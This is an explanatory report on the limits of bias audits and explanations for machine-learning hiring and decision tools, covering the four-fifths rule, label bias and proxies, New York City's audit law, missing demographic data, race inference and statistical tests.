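# Limits of bias audits and explainability methods for fairness in machine learning

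## What bias audits and explanations are meant to establish

A bias audit is a structured test of whether a decision system treats or affects groups of people differently. Employers commission audits for software that screens job applicants, lenders for software that approves loans, and public agencies for software that selects welfare claims for checking. Many of them also supply explanations, which name the inputs behind a decision, and offer both as evidence that their systems are fair. Most of these systems are machine learning models, programs that find patterns in records of past cases and apply those patterns to new ones. If the people who decided the past cases discriminated, their discrimination is among the patterns. Anyone who carries out or judges an audit therefore has to ask whether following the right procedures can show that a model is fair if it learned from biased records.

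In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2014) challenged the claim by advocates of data mining that it takes human prejudice out of decisions. They argued that an algorithm is only as good as its data, and that flaws in the data often let it inherit the prejudices of earlier decision makers. Results can also be biased when nobody in the organisation was prejudiced, because the data may reflect inequality in society at large, or the regularity that makes the software useful may itself be an old pattern of exclusion.

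Researchers gave the same concepts different names. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) called the terminology "wildly inconsistent" in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*. One worked example is enough to define the main terms.

### A hiring screener

Suppose a company receives more applications than its recruiters can read. It has several years of old applications, each with a record of whether a recruiter called the applicant for interview. The company trains a model to predict this outcome, which is called the label. The inputs are the contents of the application, such as qualifications, years of experience, gaps in employment and postcode. For each new applicant, the model produces a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely a recruiter would have been to call that person. The company sets a threshold, say 0.5, and advances everyone who scores above it.

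The company chooses the threshold, and every figure that follows depends on it. Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani point out in *Bias and Fairness*, a textbook chapter for policy analysts, that capacity sometimes determines the threshold. If recruiters can interview only sixty people, the company raises the threshold until sixty remain. The proportions of men and women among those who pass may be quite different at the new threshold.

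Now suppose the company tries the screener on 200 old applications that it kept out of the training data, 100 from men and 100 from women. Men and women are protected groups, that is, people who share a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. The screener advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the system advances, so the rates are 50% and 40%. Its impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group:

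impact ratio for women = 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80

This result falls exactly on the threshold of the four-fifths rule, which American employers have used for decades. Four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, adopted the rule in 1978 as part of common guidelines on employee selection. Under the codified text (EEOC, 2024), the agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whatever the intent. A ratio of exactly 0.8 passes, but with 39 women instead of 40, the ratio would be 0.78 and the screener would fail. That a single applicant can change the result is a good reason to treat the rule as a rule of thumb, and the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions.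 A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers.

The rule is losing its official standing. *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026), from the human resources association SHRM, reports that the commission approved a final rule in December 2026 to withdraw the guidelines. The underlying statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, remains in force. When the commission took down *Title VII and AI* (2023), its guidance on adverse impact in AI hiring tools, the National Law Review likewise stressed that removing guidance does not repeal the law. The impact ratio is simple arithmetic, and New York City's audit law for hiring tools requires it regardless of what federal agencies do.

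### Right and wrong decisions

Selection rates don't measure whether the screener advanced the right people. To find that out, the company has to compare each decision with an outcome. The outcome it has on file is the label, which is positive if a recruiter called the applicant and negative if not. The decision and the label together place each of the 200 applicants in one of four cells.

| Screener | Recruiter's record | Name of the cell | Men | Women |
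|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advances | Call | True positive | 40 | 28 |
| Advances | No call | False positive | 10 | 12 |
| Rejects | Call | False negative | 10 | 12 |
| Rejects | No call | True negative | 40 | 48 |

The false positive rate is the share of people with a negative true outcome whom the system marks as positive. It is 20% for both men (10 of 50) and women (12 of 60). The false negative rate is the share of people with a positive true outcome whom the system marks as negative. It is 20% for men (10 of 50) but 30% for women (12 of 40). The screener is therefore even-handed by the first measure but not the second, and it is often impossible to equalise every such measure at once unless the model is perfect.

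Which error matters more depends on how the decision affects people. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest looking first at false positives when a positive decision is a punishment, such as refusing bail, and at false negatives when it is a benefit, such as a food subsidy. An interview is a benefit, so their suggestion would put false negatives first. A suitable applicant who is wrongly rejected may miss out on the job, while interviewing an unsuitable one takes up an hour of somebody's time at the company.

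These calculations treat the recruiters' decisions as the truth. Suppose ten of the 60 women who got no call would have had one if they had been men, and the screener rejects eight of them and advances two. The table then counts the eight rejections as correct and the two advances as mistakes. A model that reproduced the old records perfectly would have false positive and false negative rates of zero, even though it would reject every woman the recruiters had wrongly rejected. *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (Barocas, 2019) makes the general point that when tainted examples serve as the ground truth, models trained on them look good under standard evaluation methods.

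### How training data become biased

The ten women are an example of label bias, which is systematic error in labels that differs by group. It can come from past discrimination or from a poor choice of outcome to predict. Rodolfa and colleagues note that if an analyst wants to predict crime but has only arrest records, the labels will also reflect any difference in how heavily the police patrol different groups.

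The company might try to avoid the recruiters' prejudices by choosing a better label, such as "performed well in the job". But that label exists only for people the company hired, so the model would learn from them and then judge all applicants, most of whom resemble the rejected more than the hired. The resulting distortion is called selection bias, and it arises when the people in the data are not representative of those the system will judge. Bail decisions have the same problem, because courts can observe whether a released defendant reoffends but not whether a detained one would have done so.

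Under-representation is a simpler problem, in which the data contain too few examples from a group. If only one in twenty of the old applications came from women, the model has few examples to learn what a promising application from a woman looks like, and its predictions may be less accurate for women. This can happen even when the data accurately represent everyone who applied in those years, whereas selection bias can distort data in which half the people are women.

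Proxies are inputs that carry information about group membership. Postcode is the standard example for race. In the screener, a first name or a long gap in employment may be a proxy for sex. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, add that inputs can reveal a group jointly when none does so alone, as a person's browsing history can. Because of proxies, deleting the "sex" column achieves little. Stanford's course text *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* describes looking down the feature list as the easiest check to do and the hardest to defend. A proxy can also be accurate data. The applicant may have recorded the employment gap correctly, and it may even have some bearing on the job.

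These routes reinforce one another. When labels are biased against women, a model fits them better by scoring women lower, and proxies let it do so even when gender is not an input.

Bias can also enter after data collection. Rodolfa and colleagues mention a loading script that drops records with special characters, which removes people whose names have accents. They also describe a hiring manager who trusts the model's predictions for women but overrides them for men. The hiring could then be discriminatory even if the model were unbiased, and an auditor who tested only the model would miss it.

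### Different treatment and different effects

The verbs "treats" and "affects" in the definition of a bias audit correspond to two doctrines in American law, disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of their group. Disparate impact occurs when a practice applied to everyone disadvantages one group more than others. Title VII prohibits both in employment.

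An auditor can look for direct different treatment by reading the system's code, or by changing only the recorded sex on an application and running the screener again. If the score changes, the model uses sex. To look for different effects, the auditor needs only the counts. The 50 men and 40 women are evidence of a difference in effect, but a screener with no access to sex could produce the same counts. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) describes both checks as straightforward to compute, but cautions that a difference in group outcomes does not establish its cause, which legal arguments may require.

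A proxy doesn't fit neatly into either doctrine. Prince and Schwarcz (2023) use the term proxy discrimination only for a neutral-looking practice that is useful to the decision maker at least partly because it produces the disparity. In the employment gap example, if recruiters used to pass over women, and women have more gaps, then gaps will predict the recruiters' calls partly because they identify women. The company need not intend this, since it sees only that the input improves the predictions.

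The obvious remedies for the two problems can also conflict, because an employer must ignore group membership to avoid different treatment but consider it to avoid different effects. Cofone, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, calls this a paradox for any attempt to prevent discrimination by controlling what information an algorithm receives.

A difference in effect can be lawful. Under the 1978 guidelines, a procedure with adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, for example with data showing that its results predict important elements of job performance, or has met the guidelines' alternative conditions. Where two procedures serve the employer about equally well, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Charlotte Burrows (2026), a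 former chair of the EEOC, asks of any screening device: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" She argues that the question applies to software as well as it did to the tests of 1964. The impact ratio does not show whether a device meets that standard, and a screener trained on recruiters' calls measures, first of all, what recruiters liked.

### Procedural assurance and substantive fairness

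Procedural assurance is evidence that an organisation followed prescribed steps, such as commissioning an audit, writing the documentation and giving applicants notice. Substantive fairness is the fairness of the decisions and their effects on people. The company in the example could have an audit report with a ratio of 0.8, a complete file on its data and a notice on its careers page, and still reject the women its recruiters would have wrongly rejected. A company with no paperwork might have a fair screener, but outsiders would have no grounds to believe it was fair.

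That second case is the start of a reasonable defence of procedure, because nobody can test for discrimination unless someone has kept the records. Under the 1978 guidelines, if an employer has not kept the required data and a group is under-represented in the job compared with the relevant labour market, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records. It also matters what the screener replaces. Rodolfa and colleagues warn against assuming that existing practice is free of bias, and a screener has one advantage over the recruiters it replaces, since an auditor can run it again on the same 200 applications with one detail changed.

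Problems arise when completing the steps is treated as achieving the result, and European law leaves room for this. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, but Ceccon and colleagues observe that the method and the evidence needed to show sufficient effort remain undefined. A provider can therefore document extensive effort without any agreement on what it should achieve.

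Audits, explanations and documentation each support a different claim. An auditor who reports a ratio of 0.8 claims that the screener advanced women at four-fifths of the rate for men, for these applicants and at this threshold. Error rates also measure how often the screener's decisions disagreed with the labels. Neither figure measures anything beyond the sample and the labels, which is why Rodolfa and colleagues caution that a model can appear fair by the chosen metric and still produce unfair outcomes.

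An explanation is a claim about how a system produces its outputs. The most common form is a feature attribution, a set of numbers that divides a model's prediction, or its overall behaviour, among its inputs. Suppose the average score is 0.45 and one applicant scores 0.38. An attribution might add 0.06 for her experience and 0.04 for her qualifications, and subtract 0.17 for a gap in employment. If the screener is a language model, the explanation may instead be its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before its answer. Either kind is useful only to the extent that it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually drove the output. Even a faithful explanation of this applicant's score does not show whether the employment gap is relevant to her ability to do the job, or whether the same deduction falls on women more often than on men. The company needs evidence about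 job performance to answer the first question, and the group data used in an audit to answer the second.

Documentation requirements produce the most modest claim, which is that the data came from a stated source, cover stated groups and went through stated checks. Ceccon and colleagues report that most of the established frameworks for describing datasets are qualitative, so a reader may learn that the developers considered bias without learning how much they found. But even from one accurate line, such as "label: whether a recruiter called the applicant", an auditor would know to check first whether the recruiters' decisions were biased.

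## Obtaining the data for an audit

All 200 old applications in the hiring example recorded the applicant's sex. Auditors of real systems seldom start with such complete data. Before counting, an auditor has to decide whose applications to examine, from which period and which employer, how to find out the applicants' sex and race, and whether to rely on records supplied by the employer or the software vendor. Each choice can change the impact ratio, and a bad one can make the ratio a poor measure of the employer's screener.

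### Which records to ask for

Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders (2024), in *How a Socio-Technical Approach to AI Auditing Can Change How We Understand*, recommend comparing three datasets. Training data contain the inputs, the labels, group membership and the model's predictions. Operational data are the records collected once the system is in use. They contain inputs and decisions but not the true outcomes, and usually not group membership. Reference data, for example from a national statistics office, give each group's share of the population. Two of the authors work for Eticas, an auditing company that sells what the paper proposes, but the distinction between the datasets is useful to anyone.

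An auditor who has only the training data can describe how the model behaved in development, which may differ from how it treats current applicants. Operational data cover current applicants, but the auditor cannot compute a ratio between groups without knowing the applicants' sex or race.

The reference data matter because the applicants are already a selected group. Galdon Clavell and colleagues imagine a company so well known for not hiring women that only very strong female candidates apply. The company takes care to accept men and women at equal rates, so its impact ratio is 1.0 even though the women had to be better than the men to get through. They also ask whether an auditor should approve an employer that accepts 50 of 100 men and one of two women. Both selection rates are 50%, and only a comparison with the wider population would prompt the auditor to ask why so few women applied.

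Three years of records give the auditor larger groups than three months would, but the vendor may have changed the model in that time, or the employer may have changed the threshold. With three months of records, the auditor can be more confident that one system made all the decisions, but some groups may have only a dozen members.

### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 settles some of these questions and leaves others to the employer and the auditor. It forbids employers to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city with an automated tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) defines the audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The audit must at least test for disparate impact by sex, race and ethnicity, using the categories in employers' existing reports to the federal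 government, but it need not cover age or disability.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) specified the calculations in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). If a tool selects candidates, the auditor computes the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two, such as Asian women. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor computes each category's scoring rate, the share of its members who scored above the median for the whole sample. A category's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any category.

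The auditor must also state how many people the calculations omit because their category is unknown. A category that makes up less than 2% of the data may go without an impact ratio, as long as the summary justifies the omission and still gives the category's size and rate. The employer must publish on its website:

- the date of the audit, and the source and an explanation of the data
- the number of people in an unknown category
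- the number of applicants, the rates and the impact ratios for all categories
- the date on which it began using the tool.

The law sets no threshold for passing an audit. One of the sample audits in DCWP's rule concerns a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". The scoring rate is 25% for Asian women and 75% for Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33, though the groups are very small (12 women and 16 men). The department uses the example to illustrate the calculation and does not comment on the result. Its list of frequently asked questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law requires no specific action based on an audit's findings. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, and employers have to work out what those laws require.

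The rule's default is historical data, meaning records from actual use of the tool. These records may come from several employers. An employer may rely on an audit that uses pooled records if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. According to DCWP, the other employers need not have used the tool to fill the same type of job.

If there are too few historical records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data, meaning any data that are not historical. DCWP lets the auditor judge what counts as significant and requires only an explanation of where the test data came from. It also offers test data as the solution for employers that do not collect demographic information such as race or sex, so these employers can comply with an audit of people who did not apply to them.

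### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to collect every audit that employers and vendors had published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, counting the results for each combination of tool and position as one audit. The reports came from 31 organisations, and 11 auditors had conducted the audits. The search took hundreds of hours because the researchers knew of no public register and some organisations had overwritten the previous year's audit by posting the new one at the same web address. The team found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, but a missing audit does not prove a violation because employers have wide latitude to decide whether the law covers their tools.

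Three quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. For the remaining 9%, the researchers couldn't tell which kind was used. Some of the test data had no visible connection to any applicant. In at least one audit, the applicants' scores came from a standard random-number function in Python. Random scores favour no group except by chance, so an audit that uses them can't show whether the system is biased. Another set of test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group.

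Because the law allows historical data to be pooled across employers, readers often could not tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the audit. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that shared so many identical figures that Gerchick and colleagues thought they probably drew on the same analyses. The rules may well permit this, but employers set their own thresholds, and a job seeker who reads JetBlue's audit presumably wants to know about JetBlue's own use of the tool. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* that pooling can also conceal disparities in particular jobs.

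The scoring rate is even further removed from how employers use scores. If an employer interviews only the top tenth of scorers, the share of each group above the median doesn't show who is in that tenth. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores instead.

At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. If the breakdowns by sex, by race and by combined category are counted as separate sets of results, 23% of the sets had a ratio that low. None of the low ratios came from a comparison by sex alone. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a group of non-White applicants had a rate below four-fifths of the rate for a White group. The rest showed no clear pattern.

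The 53% is evidence against the common suspicion that paid auditors publish only flattering numbers, since more than half of these audits contained a number that the client would probably have preferred not to see. It does not measure the share of tools that discriminate. An audit with fourteen combinations of sex and race has many chances to produce a low ratio, and in a group of a dozen people one or two decisions can be enough.

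The reports were less reliable on basic matters. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition because it compares each group's rate with that of the most selected group. The auditors had used some other group for comparison. The team could not find the date of first use, which the law requires, in 86% of audits, or the job in question in 62%. One auditor declared whether tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the team found no case where that auditor declared a failure.

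Missing demographic data was the most common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and several audits left out far more people than they counted.

### How far missing data can move the ratio

An auditor can work out the most that the missing people could change the result. Suppose a group has n applicants whose membership is on record, and the tool selected s of them. Another x applicants have no recorded group. If k of these actually belong to the group, and the tool selected j of those k, then the group's true selection rate is

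(s + j) / (n + k), where 0 ≤ j ≤ k ≤ x

Adding a rejected person to the group lowers this rate, and adding a selected person raises it. The rate is therefore lowest if all x people belong to the group and the tool rejected every one of them (k = x, j = 0). It is highest if they all belong to the group and the tool selected them all (k = j = x). This gives the bounds that Gerchick and colleagues used:

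s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

Dividing by the comparison group's selection rate, which the method holds fixed, turns these into bounds on the impact ratio.

Take a screener that selected 45 of 100 women and half of the men, with another 100 applicants whose sex is unknown.

reported ratio = 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90

lowest possible ratio = (45 / 200) / 0.50 = 0.45

highest possible ratio = (145 / 200) / 0.50 = 1.45

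The employer would publish a ratio of 0.90, well above four-fifths, but the records are compatible with any ratio from 0.45 to 1.45. At the upper end, women would have the highest selection rate. The official calculation would then give women a ratio of 1 and men a ratio of 0.50 / 0.725, or 0.69, so the screener would fail the four-fifths rule because the men's ratio is below 0.80.

Far fewer missing people can matter if the group is small. In the résumé-screening example in DCWP's rule, the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84. The tables omit 250 people of unknown sex or race, about one in eleven of everyone the tool assessed. If all 250 were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, the ratio would be 0.51.

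Gerchick and colleagues applied the bounds to the audits that disclosed how many applicants' group was unknown. The lower bound was below 0.8 for 70% of the impact ratios. They acknowledge that this figure depends on an extreme assumption, which is that all the unknown applicants belong to one group and the tool rejected every one of them. The lower bounds for different groups also cannot all be reached at once, because each assigns the same applicants to a different group. In the example, the 100 unknown applicants are all counted as women for the women's bound and as men for the men's.

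They therefore also tried assuming that the people with missing data were divided among the groups in the same proportions as everyone else. If women were a quarter of the known applicants in the example, 25 of the 100 unknowns would be women, and the range would narrow to 0.72 to 1.12. Under this assumption, the share of ratios with a lower bound below 0.8 fell from 70% to 28%. The researchers doubted this assumption too, because they found little reason in the literature on demographic data to think that people whose details are missing resemble the rest. Both percentages are the share of ratios for which the missing data leave a violation of the four-fifths rule possible, not estimates of how many tools break it.

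An auditor can often narrow the bounds without collecting more data, because the employer already has the tool's results for the unknown applicants. Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing the selection rate for people who did not disclose their group, which the law does not currently require, and suggest that this could tighten the bounds. In the example, suppose the tool selected 40 of the 100 unknowns and rejected 60. The worst case for women is now that all 60 rejected people were women and none of the 40 selected people were, which gives (45 / 160) / 0.50, or 0.56. The best case is the reverse, which gives (85 / 140) / 0.50, or 1.21, so the range is still wide.

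Why data are missing also matters, because some applicants decline to answer while others are never asked. In Bommasani and colleagues' study of pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on how they play online games, race was missing for about 60% of applicants. Each employer had decided whether pymetrics could ask. In such data, the applicants whose race is known may come disproportionately from certain employers, and no assumption about individuals' reluctance to answer will correct for that. The researchers used only self-reported race and excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported it, so they expected to undercount adverse impact.

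### Inferring race from names and addresses

The alternative to leaving the gaps is to guess. The best-known method in the United States, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, estimates a person's race from two of the proxies that auditors normally look for in a model's inputs. It begins with the racial breakdown of people with a given surname, usually from the census. It multiplies each share by the fraction of that racial group's population that lives in the person's area, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

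P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are White and 40% are Black, and the person's neighbourhood contains 1 in 100,000 of the country's White residents and 6 in 100,000 of its Black residents. Multiplying each surname percentage by the matching neighbourhood figure gives 0.6 for White and 2.4 for Black, so the method puts the probability that the person is Black at 2.4 / 3.0, or 80%. The calculation assumes that surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race, which is false whenever relatives live near one another.

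Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested a version that also uses first names on about 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where voters report their own race when they register. They assigned each voter to the most probable group. Of the 433,825 voters who described themselves as Black, the method classed 280,480 (65%) as Black and 140,072 as White. An auditor who wants to know what share of Black applicants the method will find needs this 65% figure. The paper's table gives an accuracy of 73.9% for Black voters, but that is the share of people classed as Black who described themselves as Black.

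Errors of this sort blend the groups together. Suppose a screener selects 50% of White applicants and 36% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.72. Suppose also that a quarter of the people classed as Black are White, that a tenth of those classed as White are Black, and that the mistakes have nothing to do with who gets selected. The auditor will then measure

classed as Black: 0.75 × 36% + 0.25 × 50% = 39.5%

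classed as White: 0.90 × 50% + 0.10 × 36% = 48.6%

The ratio comes out at 0.81, and a screener that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass.

In real data the mistakes tend to be related to the outcome, which can exaggerate the gap instead of shrinking it. Xin and colleagues matched the voters to average car insurance premiums for their postcode, age and sex. By self-reported race, Black voters faced premiums about $2.66 a month higher than White voters. Blending alone would have reduced the gap to $1.71, but when the researchers used inferred race it grew to $3.42. The method relies on neighbourhood, so it is more likely to recognise a Black voter who lives in a mostly Black area. The inferred groups therefore partly reflected where people lived, and premiums in this dataset also depend on area. Adjusting for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment brought the two estimates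 closer, to $1.74 with self-reported race and $2.27 with inferred race.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) had earlier found the same problem with mortgages, and traced an overestimate of racial disparity to assigning each person to a single group once the probability passes a cutoff. It proposed a weighted estimate instead, in which someone with an 80% probability of being Black counts as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of an applicant of other groups. Weighting avoids an arbitrary cutoff, but Xin and colleagues report that it can also be biased in either direction. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) more cautiously computes the whole range of disparities consistent with the data and the inferred probabilities. If even the smallest disparity in the range is large, the auditor has solid evidence of disparity without knowing anyone's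 race. A wide range means the data can't settle how large the disparity is.

American rules on collecting and inferring race are inconsistent. Lenders may not discriminate by race, but Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally bars them from asking about it except for mortgages, where another statute requires them to ask. Regulators therefore used inferred race in a series of cases against car lenders that began with Ally Bank in 2013, and critics objected that guesses about individuals were too weak a basis for penalties. Insurance regulators in Colorado and New York have since considered the same approach. For hiring audits in New York City, however, DCWP forbids auditors to use inferred or imputed group membership. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) noted that federal workforce reports, by contrast, allow an employer to record an employee's race by observation.

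The city's ban on inferring race keeps errors like those in the North Carolina data out of its audits. But the calculation then leaves out applicants whose race is unknown, which amounts to assuming that they fared like those who reported their race. An auditor can still publish the bounds without inferring race.

European privacy law creates a similar difficulty by encouraging organisations to collect and share as little personal data as possible. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) cites other researchers who warn that too much emphasis on this principle can hide inequalities by removing the demographic information needed to see them.

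### How much the auditor can see

Complete records are of little use to an auditor who cannot access them. Four kinds of access are common, and each lets the auditor answer different questions.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Published summary | Recompute ratios from the counts, and bounds if the number of unknowns is there | Checking the counts, or dividing them by job or period |
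| Queries to the system | Submit applications that differ in one detail and compare the scores | How the real applicants fared |
| Full individual records | Recompute every rate, for any job, period or threshold | How the model would score cases that never occurred |
| Model internals | Inspect the model's structure and test its parts separately | What recruiters did with the scores |

More technical access is not always more useful. An auditor can compute a selection rate from a spreadsheet of the screener's decisions, but not from its parameters alone without applicant records. For tests that need the internals, Gerchick and colleagues mention a compromise in which the auditor runs any test through a remote connection without seeing the proprietary parameters.

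Organisations that agree to share individual records often reduce or anonymise them first. Zaccour and colleagues tested how this affects results by simulating audits of two models, one that predicts reoffending and one that predicts healthcare coverage. They gave their simulated auditor aggregate statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records without them. The auditor only had to estimate differences between groups, which is one of the simplest audit tasks, yet reducing or anonymising the individual records could greatly increase the error. One common technique replaces real people's records with artificial ones that have similar statistical properties, and it can smooth away unusual cases, which are more likely to be members of minorities. Adding a little random noise to published totals is generally safer, because one person hardly changes a total. An organisation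 worried about privacy may therefore help an auditor more by sharing accurate totals than by sharing degraded records, although the auditor then has to trust whoever calculated the totals.

That trust depends partly on who pays the auditor. Under DCWP's rule, an auditor is not independent if they helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or if during the audit they work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the city does not license or approve auditors, and it allows a vendor to arrange an audit of its own tool and coordinate the data collection. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Gerchick and colleagues raise the possibility of "opinion shopping", in which a company looks for the auditor most likely to approve its tool, and suggest accreditation as one remedy.

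Paid auditors have the advantage of working inside the organisation, while outsiders have trouble getting access at all. Zaccour and colleagues observe that the audited organisation mostly sets the terms of access, and they cite an investigation of Instagram's algorithms that the research group AlgorithmWatch abandoned under corporate pressure. When outsiders do publish, a company that refused to give them data can dismiss their findings on the ground that they lacked it.

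Outside researchers can sometimes get both independence and access, as they did in the pymetrics study. The company gave Bommasani and colleagues the records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, under an agreement that left it no power to edit, restrict or veto the research. The researchers accepted confidentiality terms and a date on which their access would end. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier published an analysis of selection rates that found nothing to prompt legal scrutiny. The outside team reproduced the reassuring overall figures, then examined each position separately and found adverse impact that did not show up in those figures. The results differed because the outside team divided the data differently, which required the individual records.

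### Protecting the audit

An audited party can arrange the material it supplies so that its system looks compliant. The auditor therefore needs control over the evidence, regardless of who pays for the audit.

The auditor should draw the sample. This means asking for a complete list of applications in the period, checking its length against another source, such as the employer's applicant-tracking system, and then choosing cases at random or taking them all. DCWP says that if the employer limits the data to one region or season, the audit should explain why. A careful auditor would also ask for the excluded applications and check whether they change the result.

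The records should be complete, including applicants whose group is unknown and people who started but never received a score. Some cleaning is unavoidable, but the auditor should do it and record what was excluded, so that a reader can ask how the figures would look without these exclusions. Bommasani and colleagues, for example, reported removing models that had never assessed a real applicant, applications without a score, and duplicates.

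Finally, the model has to stay the same throughout the audit, and the report should identify its version. Gerchick and colleagues compared audits of the same tools from 2023 and 2024 and often could not interpret changes in the ratios, because without version numbers they did not know whether the tools had changed too. Even a cooperative vendor can become unable to repeat its own decisions. When Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics to run 1,000 past applicants through 495 of its models, the company could produce results for only 939 applicants, because it had changed its infrastructure over the years. An auditor with a fixed copy of the model, or access to one, can start by rerunning a few hundred of the recorded applications. If the new scores do not match the old ones, the records came from a different model, and the auditor should find out which before calculating anything.

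## Comparing selection rates for each decision

Once an auditor knows that the records came from the model under audit, comparing the groups takes a few lines of arithmetic. Deciding what counts as one decision is harder. The 1978 guidelines call for assessing adverse impact job by job, so the natural unit is one position, with one model and one threshold. The same applications can produce a very different result if the auditor combines positions, as the history of the hiring vendor pymetrics shows.

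### Testing a gap for chance

A group's selection rate is s = x / n, where n is the number of applicants in the group and x is the number the system selected. The hiring screener advanced 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the impact ratio was 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80.

The ratio does not reflect the number of applicants. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) compares two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, a ratio of 0.67. The first firm has 100 applicants of each sex and the second has 10. If the second firm hired one more woman and one fewer man, the four-fifths rule would show adverse impact against men instead.

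The two-proportion z-test brings in the numbers. The auditor first works out the selection rate for both groups together:

p = (x₁ + x₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

The next step is to divide the gap between the two rates by its standard error, which is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce if everyone had the same probability p of selection:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

For the screener, p is 90/200, or 0.45, and z is 0.10 / 0.070, or 1.42. If men and women had equal chances, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time, and by convention a result outside that range is statistically significant. A gap at least as large as the screener's would occur about 16% of the time, so it is not significant. The screener did advance fewer women in this batch, and we use the test to judge whether it would probably do the same with other applicants. At the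 same selection rates, the gap would become significant with about 190 applicants of each sex.

Size and significance can point in opposite directions:

| People selected | Impact ratio | z | Below four-fifths? | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 and 7 of 20 | 0.70 | 0.96 | Yes | No |
| 5,000 of 10,000 and 4,700 of 10,000 | 0.94 | 4.2 | No | Yes |

In the first row, one more selection would raise the ratio to 0.80. In the second row, chance is a very poor explanation for the gap, but the gap is only three percentage points. Raghavan and Kim warn that with enough data a test will detect small, idiosyncratic differences that may not deserve legal action. Still, if the rates had been equal, another 300 people in the second group would have advanced, so a report should give that number along with the ratio and z.

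### How pooling hides disparities

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) asks readers to imagine a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose a vendor screens applicants from groups A and B for two such positions:

| Position | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
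| Warehouse | 100 of 200 (50%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 0.71 for A | 4.1 |
| Finance | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.67 for B | 4.0 |
| Both together | 220 of 400 (55%) | 220 of 400 (55%) | 1.00 | 0 |

Each position fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, and neither gap is plausibly due to chance. The pooled ratio is 1.00 because the two disparities cancel out, but applicants from group B are still less likely to be selected for finance jobs.

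Pooling can also create a disparity that doesn't exist for any individual position. Suppose an employer selects 60% of applicants from each group for warehouse jobs and 20% from each group for finance jobs. If 300 of group A's 400 applicants choose finance and 300 of group B's 400 choose the warehouse, the pooled rates are 30% and 50%, a ratio of 0.60. The gap arises because group A applied more often for the jobs that are harder to get. A pooled figure therefore can't establish whether a vendor's system is biased.

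### How pymetrics checked its models

Pymetrics' games measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how the company builds a model from them. The employer picks 50 to 100 high-performing employees in the role to play the games. The model learns to distinguish their play from that of people drawn from pymetrics' database, and then favours applicants who play like the employees. The company says that it removes bias from each model before release.

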